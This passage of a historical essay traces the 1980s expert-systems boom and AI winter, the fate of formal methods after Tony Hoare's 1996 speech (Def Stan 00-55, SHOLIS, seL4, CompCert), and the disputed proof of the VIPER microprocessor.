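That boom was well under way when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's national society, held a panel in 1984 called "The Dark Ages of AI". Popular histories often say that Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned there of an AI winter. Minsky was not on the panel. The transcript, by McDermott and colleagues, shows that it was Drew McDermott of Yale, not the John McDermott who wrote XCON, who described the winter. In his worst case, within five years:

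- Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to drive;
- the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, and Japan would immediately leave computing;
- every startup would fail, and large companies would lose interest;
- funding for anything connected with AI would dry up, and researchers would rename their projects.

He did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, but he raised it so that researchers would discipline themselves and educate the public.

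Schank, also of Yale, gave the more specific warning. He said large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had only a slight connection to the field, some of whom had read a book about it. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the companies' presidents would then complain to people at the top of the Defense Department. Schank also admitted to a failed promise of his own. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it in ten years. He now thought that even fifty might not be enough.

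The other panellists were more optimistic. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would probably rise. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had dropped speech research in the 1970s. Ohlander, who had not been there then, had heard that the agency cut the programme to fund newer things, and he saw no chance of a repeat. John McDermott thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. When someone asked for successful expert systems other than his own, he named several but did not know how much money they saved.

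Near the height of the boom, an audience member who worked for one of America's fifty largest companies said its four-person AI group was already replacing the phrase "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI" altogether.

### The collapse

Companies that bought expert system software found, as DEC had, that a program meant to replace experts needed specialists to maintain it. The boom had made these specialists scarce and expensive, and few buyers had savings as large as DEC's to pay for them.

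The software companies had a related problem, because many sold a shell, an inference engine with no rules in it. Senator explains that customers wanted finished systems for their own line of business, because most of the cost was in collecting the knowledge, and a shell did not reduce that cost. Haigh compares these companies with relational database companies, which also started with university prototypes and bold ideas. The database products became standard, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses. A company can fill a database with records it already keeps, but the rules for an expert system usually did not exist until somebody extracted them from a specialist.

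The market for specialised hardware also declined. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, and Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold workstations designed to run it quickly. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, and the specialised machines could not keep up. DEC's secure kernel had lost customers to general-purpose workstations too. Falling sales of Lisp machines are therefore weak evidence that people had given up on expert systems, because the software could move to cheaper computers. For example, Intellicorp, a leading shell company, converted its main product to run on PCs.

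DARPA's Strategic Computing programme did well in speech recognition but disappointed in other areas, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. The agency abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Jacob Schwartz, the mathematician who had taken over its computing office that year, was sceptical of AI and cut funding for it. DARPA then quietly dropped the Strategic Computing goals in favour of high-performance computing for numerical work. The programme had also supported Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project, which became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

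AI conferences shrank after their 1986 peak, and attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By then it was spread over about a dozen specialised meetings instead of two general ones. Senator's counts of paper titles give a yearly view of the applied side. In 1989 AAAI started a separate conference for AI systems that were already in use:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
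|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The number of papers at the conference fell by almost half in four years and then levelled off, although it also depended on how many the organisers accepted. Papers with "expert" in their titles continued to appear there, but disappeared from AAAI's main research conference over the same years. Researchers seem to have abandoned expert systems faster than their users did.

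Haigh's claim, in lecture slides, that everything in Drew McDermott's worst case had happened by 1989 is too strong. Japan stayed in computing, and its project ran until 1992. Senator's account shows that the four best-known knowledge engineering companies all outlasted the 1980s. A British firm bought Carnegie Group in 1998, another buyer acquired Inference Corporation in 1999, Teknowledge survived in some form until at least 2007, and Intellicorp sold its assets only in 2019. McDermott was right about the vehicles, the backlash and the renaming. Schank was right that corporate AI groups would disappoint their employers, but budget cuts and DARPA's own disappointments are enough to explain the agency's retreat, without complaints from company presidents.

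This was a winter, because AI lost both money and standing, and unmet promises were a large part of the cause. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010, and by 2010 English-language books mentioned "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as they had at the peak. AI did gain ground in teaching. In 1991, after the market had collapsed, the main American computing societies included AI and robotics among the ten subjects that every computer science student should cover, though for only nine hours of lectures.

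### New names, narrower tasks and shared tests

Senator reports that grant proposals began to replace the term AI with substitutes such as "machine intelligence", "automated cognition", "decision support" and "optimization". "Machine intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence", but a company that sells "decision support" promises only to help somebody decide, which a customer can check. The change from "expert system" to "knowledge-based system" also lowered the goal, from matching human experts to performing at the level of a competent worker.

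The methods survived in business under such names. Database systems, including Oracle's, added rule processing, and rules became central to network security. Senator concludes that AI is often most useful as one component of a larger system. Expert systems had mostly been separate from the databases companies used for everyday work. A rule that runs inside the database is a more modest product than an automated expert, but it fits what customers were already doing.

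*Whither AI*, a later reflection on AAAI's troubles between 1993 and 1995, describes unmet expectations from the boom and continuing worry about a winter. The society tried to agree on a plan with realistic predictions of what AI could contribute over the following decade.

Researchers turned to narrower tasks, though some objected. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing the whole of human intelligence, and that the field had retreated into "specialized subproblems". But progress on a narrow task is much easier to measure. Researchers at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes. Because there are only ten digits, mistakes were easy to count. By 1996 the technology was in commercial machines that read cheques.

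Shared tests made such results comparable. From the late 1980s DARPA gave competing speech groups the same recordings, and the government's standards institute scored every group's results. A group could no longer choose its own examples, as the Georgetown linguists had in 1954, or correct its program and count the same cases again, as XCON's developers did in 1979. Researchers who wanted funding had to beat both their own score from the previous year and the other groups' scores.

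The methods changed as well. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed networks of linked beliefs that update by the laws of probability as evidence arrives. These replaced the arbitrary confidence numbers of systems like MYCIN. In language research, programs that learned from large collections of text had replaced hand-written rules by about 1992. This removed much of the maintenance work that had made expert systems fail, because when the world changed, people could train the program on new examples instead of rewriting thousands of rules. But they could no longer trace a mistake to a particular rule and ask a specialist about it.

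Companies mostly relabelled what they already had, though often more accurately. Researchers did learn something, since they changed both their methods and how they judged results. However, much of the new work came from people who had never belonged to the AI mainstream and had made none of its promises. IBM did not regard its speech group's work as AI, and many neural network researchers came from engineering, physics or psychology. These researchers stayed apart from mainstream AI even after their methods had succeeded. In 2011, when Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference and invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, few were interested.

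## Formal methods after Hoare's 1996 retreat

In March 1996, a few years after the expert systems market collapsed, Tony Hoare told a conference on the industrial benefits of formal methods that industry had done fine without them. Some people date a formal methods winter from that speech. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already made proof compulsory for its most dangerous software, but later dropped the rule. Researchers went on to finish proofs of a real operating system kernel and a real compiler, and others then tried to break verified programs.

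### What Hoare conceded

Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, started from the prediction that had justified much of his field, that errors would limit the size of programs. This seemed reasonable in the 1970s because professional software reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any of them might bring down the whole system. Twenty years later, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code that programmers changed thousands of times a year, and hardly any of it had been proved correct. The problem of correctness, Hoare wrote, had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted".

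Hoare cited a count by Donald MacKenzie, the historian of computer proof. Software errors accounted for only ten or so of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Most of those ten or so came from radiation machines that miscalculated cancer patients' doses. The count is good evidence about deaths up to 1996, but it leaves out lost money and stolen secrets.

In 1969 Hoare had feared that software errors might cause a world war, so this was a big concession. But he conceded only that large software need not fail without proof, not that proof had failed where people tried it.

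Hoare credited ordinary engineering practice instead. Managers made designers defend their work in front of experienced colleagues, who could send it back. When a test failed, good teams fixed the bug and also looked for the flaw in their working methods that had caused it. Programmers also over-engineered, checking for conditions that should never occur and writing "audit" programs that looked for implausible entries in a system's tables and reset them. Audits had lengthened the time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months. They suit a telephone exchange, where nobody notices an occasional lost call, but he would not have recommended them for air traffic control.

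Hoare's paper explains why debugging works. Customers use a program in much the same way every day, so the errors in the parts they use most show up early. The remaining errors occur extremely rarely. Suppose customers report 100 new errors a year, and each is so unlikely that it would not recur for 5,000 years. The program then contains about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors. Fixing every reported error for a thousand years would remove 100,000 of them, or 20 percent. Hoare concluded that, past a certain point, everyone is better off leaving the remaining errors alone.

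This works only while users behave in their usual way. Anderson's panel had warned the US Air Force in 1972 that a hostile user would search for flaws, and 500,000 rarely exercised errors would give such a user many chances to find one. Hoare did not discuss attackers, who would soon be able to reach almost every computer over a network.

Hoare still claimed a lot for theory. IBM's managers adopted structured programming, which avoids arbitrary jumps from one part of a program to another, after a theorem showed that any program could be rewritten that way. Hoare also credited theory with data types, which let a compiler reject some mistakes, and with the practice of hiding a module's internal details from the rest of the program. The IBM example is persuasive because the theorem addressed the managers' actual worry. The wider claim is harder to test because Hoare put practice about twenty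 years behind research and called this gap a sign of good health, so almost any lack of use could count as success.

He was similarly relaxed about promises. He wrote that false predictions were a spur to progress, and that researchers now needed them "just to maintain a declining flow of funds for research". He thought nobody should blame researchers when the early predictions that had justified their funding failed, provided that the work produced basic understanding that people could use later. That may be fair to the researchers, but a funder who accepted it could not hold them to their predictions.

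Hoare still expected proof to help with the parts of large systems where several activities compete for the same resources or the system has to recover from a partial failure. Errors there depend on exact timing, can go undetected in testing for years, and can cost millions. He thought a good specialist might now "occasionally" catch such an error before it happened, and that publishing an example would be a milestone.

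### The standard that made proof compulsory

The Ministry of Defence had taken a much stricter view. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces the origins of Def Stan 00-55, the ministry's standard for safety-critical software, to the early 1980s. In April 1989 an MP asked whether the standard would make formal methods mandatory, and the minister replied that consultation would settle how far it would do so (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 April 1989 vol 150 cc517-8W*, 1989). The controversial draft that followed required a formal specification, a formal design, and formal arguments connecting the specification to the design and the design to the code. Suppliers said this was unrealistic with the technology of the day.

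The ministry issued an interim standard in April 1991 that kept the requirement. According to Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, the standard required, among other things, proof about both the specification and the code, fully independent checking, and analysis of timing and memory use. The American Orange Book had dropped code proof and let manufacturers choose their level, but suppliers of safety-critical software to the British forces did not have that choice.

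*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes SHOLIS, which they believed was the first project completed under the 1991 rules. SHOLIS is a shipboard system that warns the crew when conditions such as wind are outside the limits for a helicopter to take off or land. Praxis, a British software company, wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. The program had 13,000 lines of declarations and 14,000 lines of statements.

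SPARK's tools read the code together with the programmers' annotations and generate verification conditions. These are small logical statements, like "x + 1 > 0 whenever x ≥ 0" in Hoare's method, that together imply that the code does what the annotations say. SHOLIS produced about 9,000 of them. About 5,900 covered only run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, and the other 3,100 covered the program's functions and safety. The tools proved about 6,800 automatically. Engineers used a proof checker for nearly all the rest, except some that depended on hardware nobody had formally described and a few that nearly repeated finished proofs.

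Producing the proofs took about 7 percent of the project's 19 person-years. The Z proofs found more faults per day of effort than any kind of testing, including 50 faults in a specification that two teams had already formally reviewed. Proving the code was also more efficient than unit testing, even though much of the unit testing came first. In one case the proof showed that a sequence of events would put the system into an invalid state, and a developer reproduced that state by pressing a few buttons on the test machine.

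This comparison calls for caution. It comes from one commercial project rather than an experiment, most of the people reporting it worked for Praxis, and they had not analysed how serious the faults were. Some faults came to light because the prover had to read the specification very closely, which a patient reviewer might also have done. Testing also found faults that proof had missed, including some in two small but critical calculations where SPARK's tools could not reason precisely about rounding. The sensible conclusion is that a project like this needs both proof and testing.

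The customer never reviewed a single proof.

An engineer who had studied the costs of LOCK, an American secure operating system, reached the opposite conclusion about efficiency. In *Proving security protocols*, a 2001 mailing list post, he wrote that the LOCK experience suggested testing found more flaws for the resources spent, and that the question was "whether you can afford to take money from your testing budget". The two projects used different tools on different problems, so neither result settles which method is more efficient for other projects.

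Applying formal methods late added greatly to their cost. Westinghouse had written the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, about 100,000 lines, without a formal specification before the British regulator asked for formal verification. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, report that the work ran from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. Much of that went on translating the English documents into mathematics by hand. Chapman describes another project that planned to convert its code into SPARK after testing it. Progress slowed badly, and the finished system did not meet its requirements.

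### How the ministry relaxed it

In August 1997 the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim version of 00-55 with a second issue, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997). Its title referred to "safety related" rather than safety-critical software, and its requirements varied with how much depended on the program. According to *Software Development and Verification to UK Defence Standard 00-56 with Formal Methods*, a page advertising Escher Technologies' verification tools, formal specification stayed mandatory at the top two of the standard's four levels. At the lower two, a supplier could leave out some techniques if it justified doing so.

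The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 (Jolliffe 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*), and a companion standard, 00-56, took its place. The 2007 version of 00-56 required a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system was safe for its purpose. It stated what suppliers had to show but not how to show it (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*). Proof was no longer required, but was one of several kinds of evidence that suppliers could use.

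This freedom caused trouble. Menon and colleagues mention the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team struggled to determine whether the engine and cockpit software was safe. People kept downloading the obsolete standard, and the ministry eventually decided to reissue it, publishing an interim third issue by 2015. The current version, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers much more than safety-critical code.

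Industry had a reason to prefer looser regulation even when proof worked. Martyn Thomas, who co-founded Praxis, attended a meeting at NATS, the British air traffic control company, about buying a system written in SPARK. NATS bought the system, though someone objected that if it gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always want evidence that strong.

### Did a winter begin in 1996?

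The case for a winter comes from a forum question that Hillel Wayne answered in Computer Things. The questioner thought interest was high in the 1980s and early 1990s, and that a winter perhaps began when Hoare recognised in his speech that formal methods could not yet scale. Wayne denied that industry had ever been interested. He had never met anyone who used VDM, an early specification method from IBM, and he thought almost no companies had paid attention to Z. The best-known early success, the software for line 14 of the Paris Metro, came in 1997, the year after the speech.

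Wayne is wrong about the lack of interest, at least in Britain. Jones and Thomas, who were there, give several examples:

- Standard Telephones and Cables trained more than 200 engineers in VDM and discrete mathematics over two to three years.
- IBM's German laboratory sent most of its active programmers on a VDM course, in project groups, with two weeks of lectures and a one-week workshop on a simplified version of their own product.
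- IBM's laboratory at Hursley worked with Oxford University from 1981 to 1993 on specifying parts of CICS, a transaction system of more than half a million lines that banks and retailers relied on.
- Praxis used a VDM specification to bid for an air traffic information system that cost more than the company's annual turnover, and promised to repair major faults free for five years. The system failed so rarely that NATS later asked for its staff to be retrained in restarting it.

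These were isolated cases. An early 1990s survey, *Formal methods use and relevance for the development of safety*, found that industry used formal methods increasingly, but still much less widely than conventional structured methods.

The CICS project is the best place to check whether formal methods disappeared because they disappointed. An IBM comparison showed fewer problems overall in the parts specified with Z, and more of them were caught early. Oxford and IBM won a Queen's Award for the work in 1992. But when some of the participants met in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Jones and Steve King, who had both worked on the project, say this was not because of the results, but because Z had not quite enough supporters inside IBM, some moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers took over. One fairly senior manager, told that Z was just mathematical notation, had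 replied "I hate mathematics". Hoare's speech cannot have caused the joint contract to end, because it ended in 1993.

The funding record doesn't show a collapse either. Alvey, the British programme that had paid for both AI and formal methods, finished in 1987. The European Union later funded Rodin, which built tools for a method called Event-B, and then Deploy, which tried them in four companies. In the 2010s the British research council still listed formal methods as an area for growth. Annual spending totals would be much better evidence than this label, but funders do not usually mark a discredited field for growth. The main European conference kept meeting about every eighteen months. This fits Wayne's view that research kept up its pace, though he admits to writing from memory and gives no count of papers.

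So there is little sign of a winter in research. The methods did decline at IBM, and they lost real standing when the ministry's mandate ended in 2005, but the two setbacks came at different times and for different reasons. Wayne's conclusion is stronger than his argument for it. He also believed that no software regulation in force in 2021 required formal methods, but 00-55 had required them for about fourteen years.

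The US National Security Agency paid Praxis to build Tokeneer, an experimental system controlling access to a secure area, to find out whether formal methods were practical. The agency could not find any faults in the system and said that the team's productivity was the highest it had ever seen, but it gave Praxis no further projects.

### What proof costs compared with the alternatives

Wayne explains cases like this by saying that methods compete on how much assurance they give for their cost. A manager who decides against proof can still choose more tests, code review, or a language that rules out some mistakes, all of which are cheap.

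Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, gives IronFleet as an example of fast progress. Microsoft researchers wrote its 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, which is four lines a day by his count and nearer six if a year has 240 working days. The 1987 estimate for verifying security software was two to six lines a day, so the rate had barely changed after thirty years of better tools, although IronFleet's programs, which run across several machines, were much harder to reason about.

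Wayne compares this with Cleanroom, which relies on careful documentation and very thorough review. Done properly, Cleanroom produces fewer than one bug per thousand lines without machine-checked proofs, and its teams deliver at least as quickly as others. Going from 90 to 99 percent correct takes far less effort than going from 99 to 100. Wayne asks whether you would prefer a phone messaging app that never crashes or one that crashes once a week but is three times faster.

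Two developments improved the ratio. One was the SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove that x + 1 > 0 whenever x ≥ 0, you have the solver search for a number with x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ 0. It reports that there isn't one, which proves the claim. Microsoft's Z3, released around 2006, made these solvers much easier to use, and many verification tools now rely on it.

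The other approach was to check designs rather than code. A model checker explores every state that a design can reach and reports any that break a rule. This takes no proof-writing, but the number of cases grows quickly. Three processes of four steps each can interleave in 12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650 ways. If each process can also start in any of five states, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as many cases, or about 4.3 million. Computers handle that easily, and engineers at Amazon Web Services used this approach to find serious bugs that took 35 steps to trigger. This is very close to what Hoare had hoped for in 1996, except that the engineers checked a model of the system and not the program itself, so nothing guarantees that the code follows the model.

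Hall, who was the technical architect at Praxis, argues that formal methods save money, because the most common errors are in the requirements and those cost much more to fix late. During the air traffic bid, the formal specification led to over 100 requests for clarification before Praxis had signed anything. Praxis kept the resulting saving because it had promised free repairs, but a company whose customers put up with bugs would not have kept it. Hoare had also observed that error rates fall when whoever made the errors bears their cost.

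### The fifteen-year initiative

In 2003, seven years after explaining how software had become reliable without proof, Hoare proposed a grand challenge to build a "verifying compiler", which would check that a program was correct while translating it. This grew into the Verified Software Initiative. Its manifesto, which Hoare, Jayadev Misra, Gary Leavens and Natarajan Shankar published in 2009, described a fifteen-year international effort to produce a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools to apply it, and a collection of verified programs.

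The term ended in 2018 if it started with Hoare's challenge, or in 2024 if it started with the manifesto. The collection exists, but it is scattered. By 2018 it included an operating system kernel, a C compiler, and several distributed systems. Verifying compilers also exist, for people willing to use a special language and write the annotations. Tools such as SPARK and Microsoft's Dafny check code against its specification before it runs.

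The coherent toolset does not exist. Each group still has its own languages and proof assistants, and a proof in one is seldom much use in another. Around the time the earlier deadline passed, Wayne described the community as "a few tiny bands foraging in the Steppe" and estimated that every expert in TLA+, one of the more popular specification languages, would fit in a large school bus. The initiative predicted well what specialists could do, but its central product, a compiler that ordinary programmers would use to check ordinary programs, did not arrive by either deadline.

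### seL4 and CompCert

The two best-known verified programs date from these years. Klein and colleagues announced the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, in *seL4* (2009). Leroy described CompCert, a C compiler, in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). The table compares them with SHOLIS.

| | SHOLIS | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 27,000 lines of Ada | 8,700 lines of C | About 5,900 lines of Coq |
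| Proof material | 500 pages of Z proofs and 20,000 lines of annotations | About 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 36,000 lines of Coq, including definitions of the languages |
| Effort | 19 person-years for the whole project | About 20 person-years for the proof | About 3 person-years |
| Main theorem | Safety-critical code meets its specification if it finishes | The C code does only what the specification allows | The compiled program behaves as the source program does |

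The proof of the seL4 microkernel needed about 23 lines for each line of C. It took 20 person-years, of which around nine went on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144.

Klein and colleagues claimed that the C code matched the specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the handling of its memory caches were correct. They stated these assumptions in the paper, and the main ones in its abstract. The promoters of "penetration-proof" kernels in 1979 would probably not have done that. Later work checked the compiled machine code against the C for one type of processor, so the proof no longer had to assume a correct compiler there.

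CompCert's theorem also comes with conditions. Wayne's summary of its specification, "this will never miscompile", is fair but omits them. The theorem guarantees that if CompCert produces a compiled program, and the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined, the compiled program behaves as the source says it should. C leaves a lot undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and the theorem guarantees nothing for a program that does anything undefined. CompCert may also refuse to compile a program, just as Hoare's division program was allowed to run forever. Leroy's proof did not cover the part that reads the C text, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file.

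### Outsiders try to break them

These lists of assumptions amount to a prediction about where bugs should turn up. Yang, Chen and colleagues unintentionally tested this prediction in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If two versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong.

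"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of random testing, during which the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code, including CompCert, though its errors were in the unverified parts. One was in its model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had relied on the assembler to reject anything too big, which it did. After they fixed these problems, about six years of computer time turned up no wrong-code errors in CompCert, a result no other compiler in the study matched. Random testing can't show that CompCert has no such errors left, but it had found them in the optimising stages of all the other compilers.

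*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, including IronFleet, found by reading and testing the code. Some could crash servers or return wrong answers to clients. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code connecting the proven part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered.

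Customers told only that these systems were verified would not have expected a server to crash, but the proofs' assumptions showed roughly where to test. The researchers built a toolkit for this testing that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had complained in 1979 that there was no evidence that proof worked as well as casual testing. By 2017 there was some evidence, which favoured proof for what a theorem covered and testing for what it did not.

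### Who uses formal methods now

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 130 specialists about the state of the field. The specialists most often chose engineers' lack of training as the obstacle to wider use in industry, a gap Hoare had complained of in 1996. That answer is to be expected from people who teach the subject, and managers who had rejected formal methods might well have put cost first.

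*Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people in companies and successful applications in areas ranging from railways to chip-making machines and cloud security. The collection shows that formal methods are now used well beyond the safety-critical work that 00-55 covered, but it cannot show how common such use is, because advocates compiled it from successes.

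In 2021 Wayne, an advocate of formal methods, saw sustained investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook, because firms that large always have a few projects where correctness matters greatly. He expected use to grow but firmly believed it would never be widespread. He made that forecast before AI systems began writing proofs in quantity.

Companies adopt lighter formal methods more readily. Jones and Thomas find it relatively easy to persuade an organisation to run a tool that looks for errors in finished code, provided that it doesn't raise too many false alarms, and much harder to have developers write formal specifications first. On Lockheed's C130J transport aircraft, about 80 percent of the mission computer's core software was written in SPARK. Before testing, the team ran only basic checks on how data moves through the program and proved nothing about it. Lockheed reported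 saving 80 percent of the budget for one very expensive kind of test, and a fault rate under a tenth of the norm for safety-critical software. Chapman, whose company sold SPARK, credits Lockheed's mature processes and precise requirements for part of these results.

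## Two processors announced as proven correct: VIPER in the 1980s and SP1 Hypercube in 2025

Most buyers learn about a proof from an announcement, because few of them can read the theorem. In the late 1980s the British Ministry of Defence and its commercial partners announced that they had proved the design of the VIPER microprocessor correct. In October 2025 the companies Succinct Labs and Nethermind made a similar announcement about SP1 Hypercube, a processor that exists only as software. Outsiders audited both processors and found that each was missing proofs.

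A processor suits formal verification because it has a fixed set of instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program, and its manual already describes what each one should do.

### What people claimed for VIPER

VIPER is short for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, for jobs where a fault could kill people, such as controlling aircraft or nuclear plants. They kept it simple so that people could analyse it. VIPER has few instructions, allows no ordinary interrupts, and halts when it detects an error. A later version worked in pairs, and both chips stopped if their results differed.

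The Ministry licensed Charter Technologies, a small company in Worcester, to sell software and support for the chip. Charter advertised VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cullyer and Pygott were hardly more cautious. They wrote in a 1987 technical paper that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs conformed to the top-level specification.

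Journalists went further. New Scientist called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and Electronics Weekly called it "failsafe" (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to go into critical military equipment delivered from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

### Four descriptions of one chip

The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail:

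- The top level sets out what each instruction does to the memory and to the registers, the small stores inside the processor that a programmer can use.
- The major-state level breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory and then doing the arithmetic.
- The block level describes the main parts of the chip, including the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit.
- The gate level lists the individual logic gates, and manufacturers build the chip from it.

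RSRE planned to prove that each description matched the one above it. Three such proofs would have connected the gates to the top-level specification, but only if all three succeeded. The table shows how far each attempt got, according to Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991).

| Levels compared | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
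| Top and major state | Cullyer's proof by hand | Invalid, because the major-state description was wrong |
| Top and major state | Machine-checked proof | Complete, but it played no part in the final argument |
| Major state and block | None | Never attempted |
| Top and block | Machine-checked analysis | Unfinished |
| Block and gate | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | Nobody showed that the patterns covered every case |

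RSRE hired Avra Cohn of Cambridge University to do the machine-checked work in HOL, a proof assistant. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) describes the first proof. The major-state machine can take 24 routes through its phases, depending on the instruction. A procedure call, for example, takes four steps. Cohn proved that, for each route, the memory and registers hold what the top-level specification requires when the machine returns to its starting point. The proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences.

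It also revealed errors in both descriptions. In one of them, the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one the processor had just fetched. Cullyer's hand proof had missed this, which is a good argument for having a computer check such proofs. Cohn called the errors minor, while Brock and Hunt called several of them "blatant". Neither found any sign of the errors in the chips.

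Cohn's proof took a million inferences but established little. It showed that VIPER's phases followed one another properly. Both descriptions of the chip used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what that unit did and would have succeeded even if the chip could not add.

Cohn then abandoned the middle level for technical reasons and compared the top level directly with the block level. RSRE had described in logic what each block computed, but had given the connections between blocks as a drawing. Cohn had to translate the drawing into logic, partly by guessing from the names of the lines, and swapped two of the names in the first attempt. The results still looked plausible, and Cohn noticed the mistake much later, while looking over the description in no systematic way.

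After several million more inferences, Cohn had worked out what the block design did for every instruction, but still had to prove that these results matched the specification. For addition, the specification computes a 34-digit binary sum and keeps the last 32 digits, while the block design computes 33 digits and keeps the last 32. The two agree for the same reason that the last two digits of 57 + 68 are 25, whether you write the sum as 125 or 0125. But this has to be proved explicitly in a proof assistant, and nobody had built a library of theorems about strings of binary digits for HOL. Money was short too, so Cohn stopped and gave the results to the designers, who read through them and found no obvious errors.

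### Testing the gates

At the lowest level, RSRE used a method that Pygott called intelligent exhaustion, which aims for the certainty of trying every possible input without trying them all. For example, exhaustively testing a gate that outputs 1 only if all of its 32 inputs are 1 takes about 4.3 billion patterns. But a single 0 input makes the output 0, so an engineer can set one input to 0 and mark the other 31 as unknown. Thirty-two such patterns, one for each input, plus one in which every input is 1, cover every combination.

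The trick doesn't work well for addition, because every digit can affect the carry. The number of patterns roughly doubles with each extra digit, and a 32-digit adder would need about 17 billion. RSRE therefore tested the arithmetic unit in eight slices of four digits each and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices worked together.

Brock and Hunt point out that a simple program can check whether a set of patterns covers every possible input. Checking that the patterns cover every output is harder, because somebody has to read the block description closely. RSRE never proved that its 6,000 patterns covered either. The tests also compared the gates with a version of the block description in a hardware language called ELLA, whereas Cohn's work started from a version in logic, which RSRE had translated by hand.

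In August 1989 RSRE repeated the gate-level check on the newer VIPER 1A, using an analysis program that depended less on the engineer's diligence. The program confirmed everything except the circuits that compare the two chips of a pair, which had too many inputs for it to handle. This left less unverified at the gate level of the newer chip, but by then Charter had been advertising a proof for more than a year and a half.

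### What the specification left out

Even a complete set of proofs would have had gaps, because the top-level specification omitted the external reset and the halt when memory takes too long to respond, two of the features that made VIPER attractive for safety-critical work. Cohn had to assume that neither a reset nor a timeout ever happened, so the chip could have had a faulty reset despite the proof.

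The specification was also vague about arithmetic. It defined the binary digits that an addition produces and a signal for overflow (a sum too big for 32 digits), but it did not cover negative numbers or define what the overflow signal meant. It therefore gave programmers no basis for proving that a VIPER program correctly added two numbers when either might be negative. Brock and Hunt contrast this with the FM8502, a processor verified in Texas. Its specification included theorems connecting the binary digits to ordinary integers, which other people had used to verify an assembler and a compiler for the processor.

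Brock and Hunt had a stake in this comparison. They worked for Computational Logic, the Austin company behind the FM8502, and Hunt had designed and verified its predecessor. But they had interviewed VIPER's designers and Cohn in April 1989, and whether the VIPER proofs were finished does not depend on the FM8502.

### The verdicts and the reply

In their review for NASA, Brock and Hunt concluded that "the claims that VIPER has been formally verified are unfounded" until RSRE met four conditions, including a formal specification of integers and a finished version of Cohn's second proof. They also wrote that VIPER had been extensively simulated and informally checked, and that its designers had specified it more thoroughly than was usual in engineering. They thought the problems could be overcome.

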